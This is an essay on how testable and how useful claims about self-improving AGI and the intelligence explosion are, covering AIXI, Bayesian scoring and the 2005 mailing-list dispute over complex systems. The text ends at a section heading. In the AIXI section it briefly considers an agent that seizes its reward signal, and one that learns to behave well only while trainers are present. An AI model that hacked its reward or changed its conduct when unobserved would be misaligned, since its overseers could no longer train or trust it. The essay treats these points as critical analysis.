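# Testability of claims about general and self-improving machine intelligence

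## What was claimed, and what a test would have to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including ones its designer did not foresee. A chess program does not qualify. Around 2000, nobody had built such a machine, but a small group of programmers and theorists was already arguing in public about what one would do, in particular whether it could redesign itself and how far that would go. Two recurring complaints were that no observation could count against the claims, and that the theories behind them, even where correct, helped nobody build or predict anything.

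Most of this debate happened outside the journals. It began on two mailing lists: SL4, for people who took the prospect of greater-than-human intelligence seriously, and the AGI list, where people who wanted to design general-purpose programs compared approaches. It later moved to the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), was central to many of the threads. SIAI, a non-profit founded in 2000, was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Ben Goertzel, who in 2001 was chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, praised Yudkowsky's writing and had his own AI designs. Richard Loosemore attacked Yudkowsky's methods on the ground that a mind is a complex system, one whose overall regularities nobody can derive mathematically from the rules of its parts. Robin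 Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The central claim predates the lists. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an early version in 1959. Good (1962) sketched the steps. Researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

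The widely quoted version dates from 1965 and comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

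"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose people build a machine M1 that meets the definition, and it is the best they can do. M1 is better than people at designing machines, so it can presumably design an M2 better than itself. That much follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't establish how much better M2 is, how long the work takes, or whether M3 improves on M2 by as much as M2 improved on M1. J. S. Hall made a related point about machines at the human level. If people can build an artificial intellect equal to themselves, that intellect can build another equal, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

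In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) named the missing quantity but gave no value for it. He described a self-improving program by three properties: its intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of that power. A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so raises its intelligence again. If the returns are too small, the program "bottlenecks". If each gain in intelligence brings about another at least as large, the program has reached what he called the Transcend Point.

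In a simplified model, where each gain is r times the size of the one before, the outcome depends heavily on r. If the first gain is 1 unit, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The program levels off at a total gain of 2 units if r is 0.5 and 10 units if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In 1998 nobody could measure r for a program that did not exist, and *Singularity Analysis* is subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses".

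Three years later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement by a system that also increases its ability to make further improvements. An optimising compiler run on its own source code produces a faster compiler, but the faster compiler generates the same code as the original, so a second pass gains nothing. In a system capable of RSI, the first round of improvement would make the system better at carrying out the second.

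The definition of seed AI changed over time. A later LessWrong entry, *Seed AI*, requires the program to rewrite its own source code without human intervention. Yampolskiy (2015) was still setting out to define seed AI and classify its varieties in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and rival definitions remain in use in 2026.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had also made a claim about the speed of takeoff. A table in *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts assumptions that are cautious for a futurist, such as months or years from self-improvement to greater-than-human ability, with assumptions that are cautious for an engineer, such as weeks or hours to superintelligence. The comparison is with a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic and a cautious structural design assumes ten times as much. An engineering assumption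 of this kind is not a forecast, so a slower takeoff would not refute it. But Yudkowsky added that he thought the ultrarapid takeoff "actually the most likely scenario", which is a forecast, so a critic may ask what would count against it.

### What could test which claim

Definitions and theorems need no experiment. A definition can be clumsy or irrelevant but not false, and mathematicians check a theorem by going through its proof. Good presented his definition of ultraintelligence and his claim of an intelligence explosion as one continuous deduction, but the claim, unlike the definition, needs to be tested by experiment.

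When the claim is that a design will work, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes intelligence as a system of interdependent subsystems on five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts, deliberation) and recommends that an AI have all five. If someone built such a program and it could think, that would strongly confirm the claim. A failure would show much less, because the builder might have left out a part, made a programming error or used too small a computer.

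The 2002 paper illustrates the difficulty. Early AI researchers had tried and failed to build intelligence without senses. Yudkowsky counts this against their approach but concedes that the argument is far too general, since researchers had also tried and failed to build intelligence that did not walk on two legs. The failure becomes meaningful evidence only with a specific hypothesis about what senses contribute to thinking. Yudkowsky's own *Singularity Analysis* had said that the Transcend Point almost certainly requires some minimum of computing power, but nobody knew how much. If a seed AI stalled, its builder could blame either the design or the hardware, and the theory gave no way to tell which was at fault.

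The intelligence explosion is a conditional forecast. A chapter by Muehlhauser (2012) states that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. This claim is testable, but only once someone builds human-level AI. Someone could then refute it by observing that the AI stays at that level.

The Singularity Institute, in a summary of its own position, did not claim to know when the intelligence explosion would occur. That is honest, but without a date, no amount of waiting can show the forecast to be wrong. Yudkowsky had been more specific in 1998. Replying to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level machines would turn superintelligent right away, he allowed that a seed AI might stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power, and he put the upper limit at ten years. He also guessed that progress would slow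 at a bottleneck, then rise sharply from below the human level and pass it quickly. His predictions would be wrong if a seed AI improved steadily through the human range or stayed there for more than ten years.

Numbers of this kind matter because "explosion" can describe many different courses of growth. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) divides the claim into a quantity (general intelligence), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Thorstad points out that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a model he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. A decade of observation would easily distinguish Bostrom's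 curve from doubling every two years, provided that a unit of intelligence had been defined first. Loosemore and Goertzel, who were jointly defending the idea of an explosion by 2012, set their target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Thorstad thinks it fair to ask what notion of intelligence could make multiples of that kind true.

### Popper's criterion, and credit by degrees

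The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which physicists at the time thought very improbable, and Arthur Eddington's measurements of 1919 could have refuted it. The psychoanalysts Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, by contrast, could explain any behaviour a patient showed, which Popper considered a weakness.

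Taken literally, Popper's criterion has trouble with probabilities. A forecast of a 90% chance of rain doesn't rule out a dry day. Yudkowsky, in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), addresses this by treating Popper's rule as a special case of Bayes' theorem. He compares probability to a fixed amount of clay that a forecaster must divide among the possible outcomes, so putting more on one leaves less for the others. Once the outcome is known, the odds between two theories are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to it.

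Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. Theory A assigns a probability of 90% to the first outcome and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three. Theory B assigns 25% to each outcome, as someone who knew nothing about the experiment would.

| What happens | Theory A | Theory B | Shift in the odds | Probability of A, from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first outcome | 90% | 25% | 3.6 to 1 for A | 78% |
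| Any one of the others | 3.3% | 25% | 7.5 to 1 for B | 12% |

A hit multiplies the likelihood ratio of A to B by 3.6, and a miss divides it by 7.5. After two hits and a miss, A is still ahead by a factor of 3.6 × 3.6 ÷ 7.5, or roughly 1.7. Over many trials A beats B if the first outcome comes up more than about 61% of the time, so A can be a better guide than ignorance even if its 90% is well off. Yudkowsky scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, because he wants two trials to get the same total whether they are scored separately or together. In base 2, A scores −0.15 for a hit and −4.9 for a miss, and B scores −2 whatever happens.

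No outcome can count against B, which is Popper's complaint about Freud in numerical form. An advocate can cheat by waiting for the result and then claiming that his theory had made it 90% likely. If he would have said so about any of the four outcomes, his probabilities add up to 360% instead of 100%. This is why scientists write their predictions down first, a rule that the essay calls a moral custom and not a theorem. The essay also borrows Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. As others propose tests, he says that the dragon is invisible, then that it doesn't breathe, then that flour passes through it. Yudkowsky remarks that the man always knows in advance which excuse he will need, so some part of him expects the garage to be empty.

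In 2005 there was no human-level machine and no intelligence explosion, which is roughly what both believers and sceptics had expected. They had given this outcome nearly the same probability, so the ratio of those probabilities was close to 1 and the observation barely changed the odds of an explosion. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the starting odds. Thorstad sets them low, arguing that sustained growth at the required speed is an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence.

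Yudkowsky allowed for theories that do not yield exact numbers, which he called "semitechnical". His example is the nineteenth-century theory of evolution. It had no equations and no genetics, and it mostly explained what people had already seen. It also conflicted with the best physics of the day, but the physicists' calculation that the Sun could have burned for at most 40 million years was wrong. Yes-or-no predictions made at 80% confidence can still do much better than coin-flipping. If eight out of ten are right, the theory gave the results about 7 times the probability that coin-flipping would. If eighty out of a hundred are right, the factor is more than two hundred million.

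The defence works for Darwin, whose theory could be checked against thousands of species, but in 2005 there were no seed AIs to check a theory of seed AI against. Twenty years later, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

### True descriptions and useful techniques

A statement can survive all of this and still be useless. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that quantum electrodynamics is true of bicycles but does not tell anyone how to build one. Someone who knows that a bicycle consists of atoms still has to find out which atoms to use and where to put them. Similarly, knowing that neurons implement human intelligence does not explain human intelligence. He thought that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain the whole subject. He also derided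 the early boast that neural networks shared the parallel architecture of the human brain, writing that the most they could have claimed was an earthworm's brain.

In the 2005 essay, Yudkowsky turns this into a criterion, calling a model useful when it is "knowledge you can compute in reasonable time to predict real-world events". Engineers who simulate the airflow around a Boeing 747 may use a program that doesn't represent atoms, even though the aircraft is made of them, because a true atom-by-atom model would take too much computation to be useful. A false model can also be useful. For example, a simulation that slightly violated the conservation of momentum might need the least computation to make a good prediction.

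Practical usefulness therefore needs its own test, which has two parts. The first is whether the theory predicts better than theory B. By the arithmetic above, B is chance when there are four outcomes and no other knowledge, so a theory that cannot beat it has no predictive value. The second is whether someone can use the theory to build something they could not have built without it. Neither a probability score nor a proof settles that. For example, theorems have been proved about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal general agent, but no computer can run it exactly.

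## AIXI: a definition of intelligence that cannot be run

Marcus Hutter published the first account of AIXI in 2000. In April 2002 he told a mailing list that he had developed "a rational decision maker which makes optimal decisions in any environment" (quoted in Dai, 2002, *Re: decision theory papers*). His only assumption was that the environment follows a computable probability distribution, meaning that some program could generate its behaviour. People on the AGI list argued for years about whether a proof of optimality helps anyone build an intelligent machine.

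### How AIXI chooses an action

On each turn, AIXI performs an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. It starts out knowing nothing about how the environment works, so it considers every program that could be producing those observations and rewards. The original formula, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes out before extending it to quantum information, weights each program by 2^(−K). K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify gets a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. This numerical form of Occam's razor comes from work that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

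After each turn, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, which gives zero weight to any program that assigned zero probability to what just happened. The agent then compares every possible plan and picks the plan π that maximises Σ w(ν) × V(ν, π), where w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν and V(ν, π) is the expected total reward from following π in ν. It performs the first action of that plan, observes the result, and repeats the process.

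Suppose the agent has a red button and a green one, can press twice in total, and considers only three programs. The first is 4 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for green and nothing for red. The second is 5 bits long and does the reverse. The third is 7 bits long, never rewards green, and rewards red only from the second press of red onwards. Their weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/128, or 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7% of the total. The expected total reward is 1.54 if the agent starts with green and 1.23 if it starts with red, so it presses green. If it gets no reward, that rules out the first program and leaves the other two with 80% and 20% of the remaining weight, so the agent presses red next.

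AIXI explores even though its formula contains no separate instruction to do so. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent tries something new when the information is likely to raise its later rewards, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. Someone must specify how much a reward today counts relative to a reward next year, because the mathematics doesn't single out one answer.

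### What the theorems cover

Hutter proved that AIXI's expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily, is at least as high as any other agent's. This is close to true by construction, since AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. "Optimal in any environment" overstates the result, because AIXI does not earn the highest possible reward in each environment.

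The guarantee about prediction has more content, and it follows from the weights. If the true environment is a program of K bits, that program starts with a weight of 2^(−K). AIXI's forecast is a weighted average of all the programs' forecasts, so it gives the actual observations at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives them, however long the run. On the base-2 logarithmic score that Yudkowsky recommended in 2005, AIXI's total is therefore at most K points below the true program's. For a 1,000-bit program, the shortfall is at most 1,000 points, even over a million years of observations.

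No result this general holds for action, because an agent sees only the results of what it does. Suppose there are two worlds, each with two doors. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. No agent does well in both. *Quantum AIXI* repeats Hutter's results that AIXI is "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising". The second property means that if some agent's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class, the AIXI-style agent for that class also achieves this. The two worlds with doors do not meet that condition.

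No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. The agent needs the output of every program, but some programs run forever without producing any, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them. Algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal gain in intelligence.

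Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per turn. AIXI-tl is computable, but it needs roughly t × 2^l steps to choose each action. If l is 100, enough bits to encode about a dozen characters of text, there are over 10^30 programs to try. A machine trying 10^18 per second would need more than 30,000 years to choose one action.

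### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same weights to define a score for any agent. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had been posting to the AGI list for years. He and Hutter set three conditions for a good definition: it should be formal, it should be objective, and people should be able to use it in practice as a test. Their own definition reads:

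Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum of its expected rewards V across all computable environments μ, with each reward weighted by 2^(−K). AIXI has the highest possible score.

In an example with only three environments, agent 1 is excellent in the first, poor in the second and hopeless in the third, while agent 2 is mediocre in the first and very good in the other two.

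| Environment | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | K on the first machine | K on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

On the first machine, the weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent 1 scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119, and agent 2 scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 + 0.9/1,024 = 0.092. Agent 1 scores higher, although agent 2's plain average is twice as high. Agent 2's success in environment Z adds less than 0.001 to its score.

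K is the length of a program, which depends on the language the program is written in. A task that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another. The theory handles this by measuring all programs on a single idealised computer, called a reference machine. The last column shows a second reference machine, on which X takes 5 bits and Y takes 3. Agent 2 now leads by 0.129 to 0.053, although neither agent has changed.

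Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of an interpreter, a program of fixed length, so K never changes by more than that length. This is the usual defence, and it works well for prediction but badly for ranking agents. A forecaster loses a fixed number of points once, and a long enough run of observations makes the loss negligible. When ranking agents, c extra bits divide a weight by 2^c, and no later data make up for it. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking above, and a real interpreter is much longer.

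Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, raised an early form of this objection, showing that the measure is biased unless the choice of reference machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, took the objection much further, even though Hutter had proposed AIXI himself. They proved that for any computable way of behaving, however poor, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They also showed that Pareto optimality does not distinguish between agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Over the class of all computable environments, every agent meets this condition, because some environment rewards exactly its behaviour and penalises any departure from it.

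A bad choice of machine can also permanently ruin AIXI's own behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 0.3 per turn by sitting still. Its starting weights put 99% on the hypothesis that any movement will bring a reward of 0 for ever, and 1% on the hypothesis that movement will bring a reward of 1 for ever. Moving therefore has an expected reward of 0.01 per turn, so the agent sits still. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards for an agent that sits still, so the weights never change. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent forgoes 0.7 on every turn.

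*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an extension of the theory, accepts that AIXI can fail in this way and recommends better exploration, for example by Thompson sampling. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, it would draw the optimistic hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, and would then get up and test it. This exploration is risky in the two-door world and others like it, where one experiment can be fatal.

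The measure is formally expressed, which is the first of the three properties that Legg and Hutter wanted. But it is objective only relative to a machine that someone has to choose, and nobody can compute it, so people who want to test actual programs have turned to substitutes such as compression contests and puzzle sets. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice of machine may also matter in practice. They mention a simpler criticism too, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to care about for people who live in one of them. Restricting the average to relevant worlds would answer this criticism, but it would require strong assumptions about which worlds are relevant.

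### The argument on the AGI list

Supporters of this work claimed early on that it had practical value. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) described substantial progress in algorithms that were "theoretically optimal and practically feasible". Contributors to the AGI mailing list were more divided. Hutter keeps some of their messages on a page titled *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One contributor explains that AIXI-tl is provably as intelligent as any other program of its length, up to constant factors, but that the constants hide the computation needed to try every other program first. He or she found the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically". Another thought the exponential growth in computation was less serious than it looked and estimated that the approach could reach human-level AGI on silicon. More than twenty years later, nobody has reached human-level AGI by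 searching through programs in this way.

In 2003 Yudkowsky raised a different objection to AIXI, telling Goertzel that it could not, even in principle, solve some physically realisable problems that humans easily solve for maximum reward. Goertzel neither saw nor believed this. Yudkowsky then offered to demonstrate it for AIXI-tl with a fair challenge that had important real-world analogues and measured success only by reward.

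Legg guessed that Yudkowsky meant a quiz on mathematical statements of the kind Kurt Gödel constructed, which are true but unprovable within a given formal system. Yudkowsky said he did not. He argued that a human who judges such statements correctly relies on induction as well as deduction, and that AIXI-tl could learn the same habits from being rewarded for right answers. He expected AIXI-tl to do far better than humans on such a quiz.

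His own example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, played between two copies of the same agent. Say that each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets nothing. An agent that assumes its opponent will cooperate with probability p, whatever it does itself, expects 0.6p from cooperating and 0.2 + 0.8p from defecting. Defecting is better for every p, so both copies defect and get 0.2. A person who knows that the opponent is an exact copy can reason that both will make the same choice, so cooperating yields 0.6 and defecting yields 0.2.

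Wei Dai, another participant, objected that game theorists do not generally accept this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality. Yudkowsky answered that Dai's definition of expected utility already implied it, because it weights each outcome by its probability given the action, and a copy's action is not independent of one's own. Years later, a LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky was grading minds on cherry-picked games, and someone else replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an obscure choice.

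The example shows a real gap, though a smaller one than "cannot solve even in principle" suggests. If the copies play many rounds, an agent that experiments has a good chance of learning that the other player does what it does, because a very short program can express that rule. In a single round, there are no earlier rounds to learn from. The human still gets the right answer by recognising the opponent as another instance of the same reasoning process, which AIXI-tl cannot do because its hypotheses are all programs much smaller than itself.

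Yudkowsky nevertheless thought AIXI useful for catching mistakes. People who defend a vague AI design can always answer an objection by promising that some later feature will take care of it. AIXI is completely specified, so if someone's intuition implies that AIXI would behave well, a critic can show that it would not. Goertzel said that he had not thought hard about AIXI and was busy with Novamente, his own AI project. He expected mathematical theory to become really useful only when it developed together with practical work, and said that Legg was more optimistic. As a test, Yudkowsky proposed that Goertzel take any mental ability he had programmed and check whether he could see at once how it would arise in AIXI. Yudkowsky also brought AIXI into his dispute with Loosemore in 2005.

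This is only modestly useful, but it meets part of the standard of practical usefulness because it lets a designer predict a specific failure. It also let critics identify a failure in AIXI itself. *The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong dialogue between "Rob B", who presents Yudkowsky's case with additions of his own, and a fictional defender named Xia, credits AIXI with bringing rigour to the discussion but argues that it is the wrong ideal to build towards. AIXI's calculations happen outside the world, with only actions and observations crossing the boundary, and the formula assumes that the agent will always go on to choose its next action with its memory intact. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that a falling anvil will end its ability to choose, even though an anvil could hit a physical approximation such as AIXI-tl.

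Xia proposes training the agent with small punishments as it approaches a danger, since Solomonoff's method is good at generalising from examples. Rob B answers that the agent would learn what its trainers punish, not what is deadly, and might also notice that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button. Some readers of a related post, *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, objected that the agent could learn more about its own situation than the post allowed. The post's author and one of the objectors eventually agreed that building an AGI is not just a matter of building ever better approximations of AIXI.

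Theorists have since accepted some of the critics' objections. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI itself is not, so it cannot consider itself part of its environment or reason about another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues list these limits as shortcomings and say that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses both with a class of environments that can contain other universal agents. Critics also disliked the reward signal, which a clever agent might seize control of instead of earning reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, and shows that an optimal policy exists when the function is continuous. Criticism from thought experiments and proofs has improved the theory as a description of an ideal agent for over two decades, without anyone having to build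 anything.

### Predictors, games and language models

Nobody can run the ideal predictor, and no simple program is nearly as good. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that powerful general predictors exist but must be complex. Any computable program that predicts the next bit of a sequence will be wrong every time on the sequence made by running it and writing down the opposite of each prediction. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also showed that beyond a certain complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving how powerful a given predictor is.

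This result counts against the hope of deriving AGI from a single neat equation. Solomonoff's formula is short only because it is uncomputable. Legg proved that every predictor fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and his proof constructs that sequence specifically to make the predictor fail. One contributor to the AGI list took him to have proved that an agent cannot predict any system more complex than itself, and concluded that recursive self-improvement must proceed by trial and error. But a very simple predictor can succeed on a very complex sequence, such as a million random bits followed by zeros for ever. And a program that designs its successor has no reason to design one that does the opposite of whatever it predicts.

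*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter (2011), describes the best-known attempt to turn AIXI into software. Its agent approximates AIXI's two impossible steps, averaging over all programs and comparing all plans. For the first, it averages only over rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, using context tree weighting, a data compression method that does the averaging efficiently. For the second, it plays out a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, as Go programs of the time did.

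The agent received no rules for any game, only observations and rewards. The same program learned optimal or near-optimal play in several small domains, including mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. It also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only a small part of the maze. It learned to find food, avoid walls and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts for points after eating a power pill.

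This was an impressive range for one program given no instructions, but the agent was far from the state of the art in any single game. TD-Gammon, for example, had reached expert level at backgammon in the early 1990s with a neural network and no help from AIXI. The parts that made the agent fast enough to be useful came from data compression and game-playing, and AIXI supplied the plan for combining them. It is hard to say whether Veness and colleagues could have built the agent without AIXI, but they did build it by following the theory, which makes it the clearest case of AIXI being used as a technique. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) claimed significant contributions to practical questions as well as theoretical and philosophical ones, but this overstated the practical contributions.

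The systems that later came closest to general intelligence were large language models, and their builders did not derive them from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that modern AI developments are "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", but they see a connection in hindsight. A language model learns by minimising the logarithmic error of its predictions over a very large body of text. A good predictor is also a good compressor, so one can regard this training as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. Recent work suggests that the predictor could also do most of what AIXI does by explicit planning. With search and decision-making added, the result resembles the AIXI recipe, though they leave open how closely today's AI agents fit it.

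This is some evidence that the description was roughly right, but weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. Solomonoff's theory implies that better compression of varied data means better general prediction. It does not imply that a neural network of a certain size, trained on a certain amount of text, could write working programs. Engineers had to train the networks to find that out.

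Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine either. But thermodynamics gives engineers a limit they can calculate. If an engine takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives it off at 300, no design can turn more than 62.5% of the heat into work, and an engineer can measure how far a particular engine falls short. AIXI is a similar upper limit, but nobody can compute its score, so a designer cannot tell how far below it a given program is.

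## The 2005 dispute over complexity theory and Bayesian theory

In September 2005, Richard Loosemore told the SL4 list that admirers of theories like AIXI were making a basic mistake. He thought they had confused a definition of what an ideal reasoner would conclude from its evidence with an account of the machinery that does the reasoning. He also thought the study of complex systems gave good reason to expect that machinery to look quite different. Yudkowsky asked him for one result from that field that had helped anyone make a prediction. Loosemore refused and asked in return for a working Bayesian machine, which Yudkowsky did not have.

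### Epicycles and lift

The dispute grew out of an earlier message in which Loosemore sorted the people who study minds into communities. Yudkowsky added people who study Bayesian probability theory, decision theory and information theory, and wrote that they did not see intelligence as "a sacred mystery". Loosemore replied that they thought intelligence was so simple that it involved only Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities by Bayes' theorem. *The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005) reprinted these remarks below a longer statement of his case.

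Loosemore compared the Bayesians to the followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In Ptolemy's system, a planet travels round a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one, which explains why Mars sometimes appears to turn back in the sky. If the predictions drift, an astronomer can add another circle. With enough circles he can reproduce almost any repeating path, so a good fit is no evidence that the planets really move on circles. Loosemore thought the Bayesians had likewise mistaken a formalism that approximately described a system for the mechanism inside it.

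Yudkowsky denied this, saying that Bayesian inference and expected utility measure the power of an intelligence, much as engineers measure the lift of a wing. Someone who cannot measure lift has little hope of building an aeroplane, but the measurement doesn't supply a design. An engineer can compare the lift of two wings in a wind tunnel without knowing why one lifts more. Similarly, the logarithmic score from *A Technical Explanation* can rank a person, a rulebook and a neural network as weather forecasters, however each produces its forecasts.

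If Bayesian theory is only a standard of measurement, the comparison with epicycles fails, because such a standard is supposed to apply to every case. But Yudkowsky went beyond measurement when he bet that he could describe how AIXI, with infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real-world intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore replied that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same offer with infinitely many epicycles. This was a fair objection, because an explanation made after the fact with unlimited resources can accommodate any subtlety, and by Yudkowsky's own standard that does not count in a theory's favor.

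Yudkowsky then asked the other side for one piece of technical understanding from chaos theory that was useful for "making better-than-random guesses about specific observable outcomes". He suspected that the field's enthusiasts felt they had understood something important while still spreading their probability evenly over every outcome, as theory B did in the four-outcome example. He did not claim to have refuted the field, and he allowed that if he studied it he might wonder how he had ever managed without it. But he had limited time for study and other people were recommending other subjects. One good example would move this one to the top of his list.

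Physicists could have met the demand as Yudkowsky worded it. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum calculated how a wide class of systems becomes chaotic. Their cycles repeatedly double in length, and the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669. Experimenters later found ratios close to this in heated fluids. Loosemore could not use the example because he insisted that chaos theory was a different subject from complex systems and was irrelevant to AI.

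### The argument from the Game of Life

Loosemore asked readers to imagine a system of many simple, nearly identical units that exchange messages and adapt to one another. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some lock up soon after starting. A few settle into orderly behaviour, and he called these complex. He said that their large-scale regularities do not appear to be mathematically derivable from the units' rules, and that similar regularities occur in systems with very different rules.

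Loosemore's example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The rules do not include movement, yet one pattern of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Another pattern, the glider gun, produces gliders indefinitely. Loosemore asked for equations that would take the rules and output a description of every regular form. He said nobody would ever find such equations because they do not exist.

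Loosemore's narrow point about mathematics was well supported, although small patterns can easily be found without equations. A square of 3 by 3 cells has only 512 possible patterns, so a program could find the glider at once by running each pattern for four steps and reporting any that reappeared in a new place. This method is impractical for the gun, because the first one discovered fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, which has about 10^97 possible patterns. Mathematicians have also shown that patterns in Life can imitate any computer, so by Turing's result no general procedure can identify the patterns that eventually die out.

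People can still predict and use some of what they find in the Game of Life. For example, a glider will move 100 cells along its diagonal in 400 steps, unless it hits something. Hobbyists have built working computers in Life out of gliders and glider guns. Similarly, no method can predict the behaviour of every possible program, but programmers write programs whose behaviour they can predict well enough.

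Loosemore's inference about AI also relied on a claim about designers, who he said choose a system's local rules because those rules resemble the behaviour they want from the whole. They want a machine that reasons in a Bayesian way, so they build it from small parts that do Bayesian calculations. He thought nothing justified assuming that the whole would behave like its parts. It was like laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where the first few fit but gaps open up further out. A machine that started with some well-structured knowledge from its programmer might work well for a while and then gradually stop working.

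He later invented an example to show how this could happen. Suppose evolution built minds out of units that mostly behave like tidy concepts, combining and forming new ones, but that also conflict with one another in a way that looks wasteful. An engineer would copy the tidy behavior and leave out the conflict. If the balance between the conflicting units makes the whole system intelligent, the copy will never work well. The engineer also cannot work out the missing mechanism from the copy's poor performance, because the two do not resemble each other.

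Loosemore's forecast that a Bayesian machine will stop learning is the closest his messages come to what Yudkowsky had asked for. It concerns something observable, and a machine that kept learning would be evidence against it. But Loosemore did not say how much the machine would learn first, or how to tell a failure caused by complexity from one caused by a programming error.

### Loosemore's refusal and his counter-demand

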